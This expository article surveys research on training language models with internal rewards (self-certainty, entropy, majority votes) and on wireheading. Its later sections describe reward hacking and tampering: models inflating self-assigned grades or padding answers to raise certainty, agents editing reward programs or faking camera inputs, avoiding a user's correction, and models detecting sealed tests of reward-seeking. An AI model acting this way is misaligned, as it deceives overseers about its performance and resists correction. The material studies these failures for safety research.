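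## What happens when language models are rewarded by their own internal signals?

Developers already train many language models on a mixed payoff. A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. This reward is a score from outside the model. It may come from a *checker*, a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers then subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with.

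### The drift penalty

The full payoff is

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and r is the score. The starting model is π₀, the model in training is π, and λ is the mixing weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. For a single answer, the penalty is λ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use a known solution for the best policy under this payoff. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one answer has a starting probability of 0.2 and a score of 1, and the other has a starting probability of 0.8 and a score of 0. With λ = 1, multiplying gives 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the first answer and leaves the second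 at 0.8, so the first answer's new probability is 0.54/1.34, or 0.40. A smaller λ allows the model to move further from its starting probabilities.

| Drift weight λ | Probability of the answer that scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

The penalty is internal by the dependence test because it changes when only the model's own probabilities change. If the model gives the first answer before training, the penalty is log(0.2/0.2) = 0. If it gives the same answer after training with λ = 1, the penalty is log(0.40/0.2), or about 0.7, even though the text and the score are the same.

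Unlike a potential-based bonus, the drift penalty changes the best policy. With λ = 1, the best policy still gives the lower-scoring answer 60 per cent of the time. Developers accept this because the score may be wrong. If the answer that scores 1 is actually a mistake, the table shows the probability that the trained model will make it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from a flawed score grows as the score's errors get larger and as λ gets smaller. They also show that, under mild assumptions, averaging several reward models reduces this loss. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad, so it slows both.

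### Certainty as the reward

A checker needs solutions that somebody has already worked out. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the external score with the model's *self-certainty*. Before writing each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities p are from being all equal, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

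i = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p)

U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the question. The method relies on the observation that models tend to be less certain about problems they can't solve.

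Zhao and colleagues used a standard algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation*. The model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward's units and baseline cancel, so certainties of 12, 13 and 14 have the same effect as 1, 2 and 3. The researchers kept a drift penalty with a weight of 0.005, which made the whole payoff internal.

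The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and 7,500 mathematics problems with seven answers to each. The table gives the percentage correct on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and the harder MATH500), a test of writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and a test of predicting their output (CRUXEval-O).

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
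|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the known solution | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty did almost as well as the known solutions on mathematics and better on programming, which the training did not include. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it transfers better because it rewards the whole text and not only the final answer. The programming gain depended on the drift penalty. Without that penalty, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 8.1, below the untrained model's, while MATH500 fell only to 59.8.

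Some of the gains elsewhere came from learning to give coherent answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model answered chat-style questions with repetitive gibberish and scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K. After training on self-certainty, it scored 71.1 per cent. The model could probably already do most of this arithmetic and learned to express it in its answers.

The reward also has to change with the model. When Zhao and colleagues measured certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed at around the hundredth update. Measuring certainty with the current model prevented this in their runs. A model that writes out a grade for its own work can inflate its reward more directly, by giving itself a higher grade.

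### Low entropy and self-agreement

A closely related method rewards low *entropy*, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The two four-token examples have entropies of 0.94 and 0.17, so the second earns a higher reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward and notes that exploration methods mostly raise entropy instead. Unlike curiosity, which leads an agent to seek out what it can't predict, this reward teaches a model to write text it finds predictable.

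Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward a language model for agreeing with itself. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common final answer as correct. Each answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. If the correct answer comes up 30 per cent of the time, the vote will nearly always pick it when no wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time, but will usually pick a wrong answer that comes up 40 per cent of the time.

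For each test, the model trained on the questions without their solutions and then took the test. These are some of the scores before and after training. AIME 2024 and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
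| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even on tests it hadn't trained on, which suggests that it hadn't merely adapted to the test questions used in training. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models beat the majority vote of the model they started from. This is possible because the vote is repeated as the model improves, so the labels can improve too. But one Mistral model fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME 2024.

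### How self-reward sharpens a model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the failures by what they call *sharpening*. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by more. If p is the probability of the winning answer and β the weight of the drift penalty, a full round of optimisation gives

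p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β = 1, and the model gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the correct one 35 per cent and others 25 per cent. If the wrong answer wins the vote, its probability rises to 64 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after four, by which point the correct answer has fallen to 1.6 per cent. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the correct answer would rise to 97 per cent instead. In both cases the reward favours the answer that started five percentage points ahead, so it helps only when that answer is correct.

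He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely. In each round, they measure drift from the latest version of the model. A penalty for drifting from the original model would keep the wrong answer's probability from rising above 64 per cent in this example. At a weight of 0.005, however, that penalty would have no practical effect, because it would let the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

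Certainty and entropy rewards also sharpen the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that self-certainty and two versions of the entropy reward all reduce the model's entropy, although two of the three proofs assume a model that stores a separate number for each choice.

### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues tested how long the gains last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with the majority vote as its reward. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained on the correct solutions. Later its reward kept rising while its test scores fell, because it gave the same wrong answers more and more consistently. The researchers also varied four settings, including the strength of the drift penalty, across five internal rewards. Nearly all runs eventually got worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

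The form of the collapse depended on the reward formula. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is predictable. Adding 900 perfectly predictable tokens to an answer of 100 tokens with an entropy of 1 each lowers the average from 1 to 0.1.

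To see what improves during the early phase, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether they were correct and whether the final answer was in the required format.

| Answers | Before training | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 205 | 206 | 235 |

The score rose by 28 in the first 20 steps, but the total number of correct answers fell from 291 to 289, so the whole gain came from formatting. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of incorrect answers.) Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to the model using fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which it uses when it starts to question what it has written. In Qwen3-1.7B the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034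 over 80 steps. This fits their account of growing overconfidence, but it doesn't show that using fewer of these words caused the errors.

Results differ on how soon self-certainty fails. Zhang and colleagues generally saw a decline after about 20 steps, while Zhao and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same problems for two full passes and reported stable accuracy. He and colleagues found that batch size and the number of answers per question strongly affect the timing, so differences in settings may explain the discrepancy.

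### How errors spread

Wrong majority votes appear to cause the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority-vote labels with training that left out the wrong ones. The labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable. This isn't a remedy, because finding the wrong labels requires the correct solutions.

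An error on one question can also affect others, since all the answers come from the same network. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this by analysing a single problem, then linking many problems through a shared parameter. In experiments by He and colleagues, every run had 600 updates, and training caused collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The model trained on 512 problems had also drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those questions without changing its general behaviour.

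In a harsher test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The model became consistently wrong on these problems, yet its scores on two mathematics competitions improved. They had seen something similar when training on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. But training on problems it got wrong could still correct its answers to other problems.

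Training the model to answer one question more consistently seems to make its answers more consistent in general, which helps wherever its most common answer is correct. Better formatting could produce the same results, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. They do rule out the simple idea that the model improves by learning correct answers from its votes.

### Gains from random rewards

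A model that can improve by training on wrong answers may not need an informative reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

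The review describes three competing explanations. One is a side effect of *clipping*, a rule that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can't rise above 0.024 in one update, but a token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit because its probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens. On this explanation, it reinforces the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps Qwen with mathematics.

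Another explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The remaining explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. The argument for this is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and warns that low entropy can lock in a poor solution.

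The prompt also affects the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction evidently prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

An experiment with internal reward needs a control that trains the same model on random rewards with the same settings. Zhao and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-3B, and it severely damaged the model, so random updates can't explain their gains. The gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from self-agreement are harder to interpret, because in other experiments random rewards alone raised its MATH500 score by more than half as much. Llama's smaller gain of 15 points is better evidence that rewarding self-agreement helps,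 because Llama barely responds to random rewards.

### Which starting models benefit

Zhang and colleagues found that models with high initial entropy gained most. They blended a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly when rewarded for self-certainty, while those at 0.44 or below, including the pure instruction-following model, hardly improved. This fits the explanation that the early gains come from learning to follow the required format, which an instruction-following model can already do.

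He et al. seem to find the opposite, because their base models had higher entropy and collapsed sooner. By step 200, almost none of the rewards that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave itself were accurate, while a version already trained on worked examples of reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns how much a model can gain and the second how long it can train before it collapses. A base model can gain more early on, but its favoured answers are less reliable.

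He and colleagues measure how quickly a model collapses by counting the steps until the accuracy of its self-assigned rewards falls below 1 per cent. Models that take longer to reach that point also gain more from ordinary training on correct solutions. For seven models, the count used 1.19 billion tokens and no correct solutions, while the ordinary training used 6.66 billion tokens. However, seven models from three families are a small sample, and the correlation may partly reflect differences between the families.

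### Adding an external check

Since internal signals can't tell a confident mistake from a confident success, the obvious remedy is to combine them with a check on correctness. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two ways on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Correctness | 83.6 | 63.6 |
| Both at once, with equal weight | 81.7 | 63.2 |
| Correctness for two passes | 83.4 | 64.4 |
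| Self-certainty for one pass, then correctness for one | 83.8 | 67.2 |

The equal mixture did worse than correctness alone, perhaps because the two rewards cancel when they disagree. If a confident wrong answer scores +1 for certainty and −1 for correctness, its total is 0, so training doesn't discourage it. Nor does training encourage an unsure correct answer, which also totals 0. Using self-certainty first and correctness second avoids this conflict and gave the best scores. Its lead on MATH500 is 14 problems out of 500, which is promising but not conclusive.

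A *calibration* term rewards confidence only as far as it is justified. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and its payoff is

c − w(q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Suppose w = 1 and the answer has a 30 per cent chance of being correct. Stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Correctness alone would pay 0.3 in both cases and give the model no reason to report its doubts. A reward for certainty alone would favour the false claim.

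A weight w above 1 can reward a model more for a wrong answer than for its best guess. With w = 2, an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.2, earns 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns exactly 0. Keeping w at 1 or below removes the incentive to give wrong answers.

An *exploration* term rewards variety, so it has the opposite effect to a certainty reward. The simplest version adds w times the model's entropy to the score for correctness. Correctness alone gives the model no reason to keep using two valid methods, but an entropy bonus does. Apart from a constant, the bonus is the same as a drift penalty measured from a model that gives every option equal probability, which makes it risky with a large vocabulary. If one token is correct and 100,000 others are wrong, the best policy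 gives the correct one at least half the probability only if w is below about 0.087. The ordinary drift penalty is safer because it preserves variety only among text that was already plausible under the starting model.

Curiosity can also guide the choice of questions. In a system called R-Zero, one model sets problems for another and earns the most reward when the solver's confidence is near 50 per cent, which should favour problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. But an ambiguous question can also split the solver's answers evenly, however much the solver learns, so this reward has a version of the noisy-TV problem.

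Other mixed rewards build an external check into the internal signal. In RLP, which He and colleagues also describe, the model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing text, and its reward is the information that the reasoning adds about that token. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 1 bit. Becoming more certain of a different token would lower the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to the majority vote, so that a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common.

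### Attempts to delay the collapse

Much of the work in 2026 tries to slow the process by which confidence becomes a less reliable sign of correctness during training. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the certainty of several answers across different stretches of text. An answer earns a positive reward only if it does well in enough of these comparisons, and the method leaves unreliable answers out of the update. They report that accuracy holds up better over long training, and that as few as four answers per question are enough when training on test questions.

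Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combine several internal rewards and restrain the few tokens that cause most of the loss of entropy. They report that this substantially delays the collapse and performs nearly as well on mathematics and programming as training with known solutions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) extends the study of certainty rewards to programming. Combining rewards or improving the filtering cannot correct an error that the model makes confidently and consistently, so on those questions such methods can be expected only to delay the collapse.

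*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another weakness of majority voting. Reducing dozens of answers to a single label discards everything else about their distribution. A label that wins by 60 answers to 4 is treated the same as one that wins by 20 to 19, although the second is much less trustworthy.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no general way to predict when a model's own labels will be reliable. Zhao, Zuo, He and their colleagues also experimented only on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so the point of collapse could be quite different for larger models or other subjects. A developer using internal reward can limit the risk by keeping a few hundred questions with known solutions out of training and stopping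 when accuracy on them starts to fall. This takes far fewer solutions than training on correctness, but it still depends on an external measure.

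## Does a trained agent pursue its payoff, and can it corrupt the estimate?

Language models that trained on their own majority votes received more and more reward while their answers got worse. Training can produce this result even in a model that doesn't aim for reward. In the learning loop, a payoff is an *update signal*, a number that makes some actions more likely in future. It becomes the agent's *aim* only if the agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. The difference matters for *wireheading*, which means raising the reward signal without bringing about what the signal was meant to indicate. An agent that aims for reward will look for ways to do this, while other agents find one only by chance.

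### Reward as an update and reward as an aim

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent need not come to pursue the signal used to update it. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about finding rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the agent later discovers what the button does, it will use the concerns it already has to judge whether to press it. It will then have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

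Suppose the workshop robot can fetch a can for a reward of 10 or press a button for a reward of 100, and at first it presses the button once in 1,000 runs on average. It then has a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 100 runs without pressing the button. A policy-gradient method strengthens actions the robot has taken, so after those runs the robot is more likely to fetch the can and even less likely to press the button. Given unlimited runs, it would eventually find the button. But proofs that learners reach the best policy assume that they try everything, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

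Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every training room, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to do that.

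He accepts that some agents will aim at reward. For example, someone who thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be, and then enjoys it, strengthens that way of thinking. He also limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked an effect of pretraining. A language model is trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already represent reward in ways that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

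Planning makes a large difference, because a robot that has read the manual for the reward button can compare 100 with 10 and press the button on its first run. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, Seth Herd argues that the systems whose safety matters most will plan like this. He expects them to pursue reward even more than humans do unless their makers take great care to prevent it.

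This reply depends on what the planner has learned to value. A planner whose value function rates delivered cans highly has no reason to press the button, even if it understands the manual. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests that an unexpected reward mainly raises the value of whatever had just become active in the agent's model of the world. That might be the idea of a can, the idea of reward, or both. On his account, an agent may come to want its own reward signal, but it won't necessarily.

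*When is reward ever the optimization target* also argues that model-free training can create a planner. Its example is a network that has learned to change options after five failures in a row. Suppose the good option gives a reward half the time, the bad one never does, and the odds that they have just swapped are 1 to 20. Each failure doubles those odds, so they are 16 to 20 after four failures and 32 to 20 after five. A network that changes after the fifth failure behaves as if it had estimated the odds and chosen the option with the higher payoff, although the training algorithm contains no model of the environment.

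Critics of Turner also point out that reward and task rarely match perfectly. If the scorer is wrong on one task in 20, a model that always does the task earns an average of 0.95, while one that works out what the scorer rewards can earn 1. Training should then favour the second model. But the agent may settle on the task early, while reward and task still match, and later understand its situation well enough to protect that aim. Whether it can do this before training changes the aim probably depends on the training method and on what the agent knows at the start, so neither argument is decisive for all agents.

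### Seeking whatever gets a model selected

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several aims that training could produce. In its account, an action leads to a reward, then to an update, and finally to the model's influence once developers deploy it. A model could score well in training by aiming at any of these three outcomes. All three are simple goals that apply in every training task, so an argument that makes reward-seeking plausible also makes the other two plausible.

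The post describes three main types of *fitness-seeker*. One seeks high reward over the whole *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another seeks high return only for its current action. The third seeks to be the model that developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward.

If a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, a model that cares only about the reward for its current action behaves the same as one that cares about reward over the whole episode, because every action shares that reward. The two can behave differently if training credits each action only with its own score. If an action gains 2 but lowers later scores by 3, the first model takes it and the second doesn't. Developers can distinguish a model that seeks influence through deployment by offering it control of its own reward in a sealed test. If taking control earns 100 and ordinary work earns 1,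 a model that seeks reward and believes the offer should take control. A model that seeks influence should do the ordinary work, because developers might discard a model that they catch rewarding itself.

Developers who remove every reward-seeker they find may therefore be left with models that seek influence or that have learned not to believe such tests. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real models to have mixed and unstable motives. The post relies mainly on reasoning about selection, although it also reports signs of reward-seeking variants in some current models. If the argument is right, changing the terms in a payoff may change what a model does in training without changing its aims.

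### Altering the reward function or its inputs

An agent that aims at its payoff has a reason to interfere with whatever produces that payoff, if it is able to and the interference would raise the reward it receives. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two types of interference. The agent can alter the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a number, or it can alter the information that the program receives.

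Suppose the workshop robot has 10 steps left and needs 2 steps to deliver each can. An onboard program gives it a reward of 10 for each new can its camera sees on the shelf. In 2 steps, the robot could instead edit the program to give 100 per can, or tape a photograph of 20 cans to a corner of the lens. The table compares these plans by three measures, without discounting.

| Plan | Cans delivered | Reward received | Present program, expected images | Present program, believed cans |
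|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver cans throughout | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Edit the program first | 4 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Tape up the photograph first | 4 | 240 | 240 | 40 |

A robot that maximises the reward it receives will edit the program. To prevent this, the designer can make the robot judge every plan by its current program, a method that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work in 2007. The robot then scores editing lower than delivering, because its current program values four cans at 40. But this robot still tapes up the photograph, because its current program would count the cans in the picture. If the program instead counts the cans that the robot believes are on the shelf, the photograph adds nothing, because the robot knows it's a photograph. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialist agent would refuse to tamper for much the same reason.

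In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed rewards based on an agent's beliefs. The reward program must read those beliefs correctly, even after further training. For example, one version of the agent's model might use (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90 per cent confidence that a can is present, and a later version might use (0.1, 0.9). The same program would then reward the opposite belief. The agent's model also has to be accurate, although *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that an inaccurate model causes simpler and more urgent problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

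Judging plans by the present program causes another problem if the owner needs to correct that program. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that should bring diamonds to a goal area but starts with a program that rewards rocks. A user will correct the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for rocks or diamonds.

An ordinary reward-maximiser makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. A second agent uses its present program and foresees the effects of a correction, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third plans as though its present program will control all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes by, receives the correction, and collects diamonds. The third design suits an owner who expects to make corrections, but the second better protects the program against accidental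 changes.

These results hold only if the reward program affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If others could read the program, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The program must also reward states of the world and not its own future contents. Everitt and colleagues prove that some incentives are absent when such conditions hold, but their designs don't ensure that the original reward describes the task well.

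### Steering the lessons

An agent that learns its reward function can corrupt the estimate without changing any code. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* showed with its riggable agents that an agent can choose evidence that leads it to learn an easier goal. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent in a small grid can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward is 10 for getting money as a banker, 1 for getting a stethoscope as a doctor, and −0.1 for every step.

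In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. It should collect the stethoscope, for a total reward of 0.9. But until the agent asks, its learning rule gives each career a probability of one half. The agent therefore avoids its parents and collects the money, which it values at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the reward it would have learned by asking, it earns −0.1.

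An agent can corrupt its reward estimate even if its actions don't change what it learns on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent should try to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it is rewarded for losing. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the average is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

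The paper's remedy is to have the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default is to ask the mother. An agent that already knows her answer then collects the stethoscope without asking, and gains nothing by avoiding her. The designer has to define the default carefully, and the agent has to predict what would have happened under it. The remedy also conflicts with making the agent easy to correct, because a learning process that people can change while it runs is almost certainly open to rigging.

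### Are internal rewards easier to corrupt?

Everitt and colleagues leave the incentives created by internal objectives to later work, but their distinctions help show where the risks are. An internal reward is computed from the agent's memory, predictions or confidence, which the agent constantly changes as it operates. For example, a robot with a count-based novelty bonus could restore the full bonus for a familiar place by erasing its visit counts.

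Judging plans by the robot's present counts would remove the incentive to erase them. But the designer can't freeze the counts, because they have to rise as the robot explores or the bonus would never fade. The planner has to accept changes due to visits and reject changes due to deletion. If the robot controls all the records, visit counts are also harder to check than a can counter, which the owner can compare with the shelf.

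An internal reward is harder to corrupt when something outside the agent's control constrains the quantity being rewarded. For example, an owner can measure a battery's charge with a separate meter. A confidence score that the agent writes for itself has no such constraint.

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent choose its own inputs, and argued that many simple agents would use it. A reinforcement learner's payoff depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with ones that signal the maximum reward, regardless of what happened in the environment. They found that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive with its code intact.

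They compared it with agents that seek goals, accurate predictions or knowledge, and only the knowledge-seeker behaved entirely as expected. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines this agent as one that aims to explore its world completely and needs no external reward. Inside the box, it would see only what it had chosen to see and would learn nothing about the world, so it has no reason to enter.

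Other forms of curiosity don't give the same protection. An agent rewarded for prediction error could fill the box with random images, recreating the noisy-television problem. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions could show itself the same image forever.

In a mixed payoff, even a true reward for information protects the agent only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the box supplies 10 units of apparent external reward per step and no information, while the world outside supplies 2 units and 1 bit of information. Staying outside is worth 2 + w per step, where w is the mixing weight, so the agent prefers the box unless w is above 8. Once the agent has learned everything it can about the world, staying outside is worth only 2 per step, and it prefers the box however large w is.

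### Separate rewards for separate parts

An agent can also corrupt its estimates without planning to, if one reward trains every part of it. Byrnes argued in 2021 that some parts therefore need different rewards. One of his examples is a young bird that must learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising. Let q be the quality of its song, from 0 to 1. If the whole brain receives q as its reward, a poor singer gains little from practice and forages instead. If the whole brain receives 1 − q for practising, the bird practises but learns to sing badly. The conflict disappears if the part that controls the voice receives q and the part that allocates time receives 1 − q for practising. Byrnes reads research on songbirds as evidence that they evolved this arrangement.

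His other example, about wishful thinking, is a camper named Ned whose whole brain changes after any bad event so as to make such events less likely. When a huge spider runs at Ned, this learning could teach him to avoid the outback. It could also change how his brain interprets what he sees, so that he doesn't recognise the spider next time. Both changes reduce the bad signal, but only avoiding the outback keeps him safe. For the same reason, the critic in an actor-critic system needs its own training for accuracy, which the actor must not be able to alter.

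One objection to Byrnes is that a capable agent with a single reward could eventually learn to practise, or to see spiders clearly, because both bring more reward later. He replies that reward can't teach an agent that wireheading is bad, since wireheading brings high reward by definition. This is a good argument against relying on reward alone, but Byrnes accepts that the parts of a divided agent may deceive or manipulate each other. He suggests giving an AI system that designs solar panels a separate reward for honest communication, so that it doesn't choose its words to advance the project. The planning part would still have a motive to influence the speaking part.

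### Language models that grade themselves

A self-assigned grade is an extreme case of an internal reward, because the model can set it to any value in a single action. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that a reward-maximiser will exploit such a grade if one action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most some lower amount r. Always choosing the maximum-reward action gives the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Doing one honest step before switching to that action gives at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. If honest work earns at most 0.8, starting with an honest step loses at least 0.2.

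They then tested whether training would find this exploit. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. A measure of overlap with reference summaries provided the score for the third task. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting trained the models under three conditions:

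| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward. On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the self-grade condition, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

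The average grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and by about 0.55 in the honest condition. More than half of the self-grade gap was present even when inflating the grade earned nothing. The remaining 0.37 may not all be grade inflation, because the gap also widens if the model stops optimizing for good summaries and its accuracy falls.

The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating their grades sooner on ambiguous tasks, where honest work has a lower expected reward, but didn't test this explanation. Mistral inflated its grades in the self-grade condition but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn to exploit its reward without abandoning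 the task.

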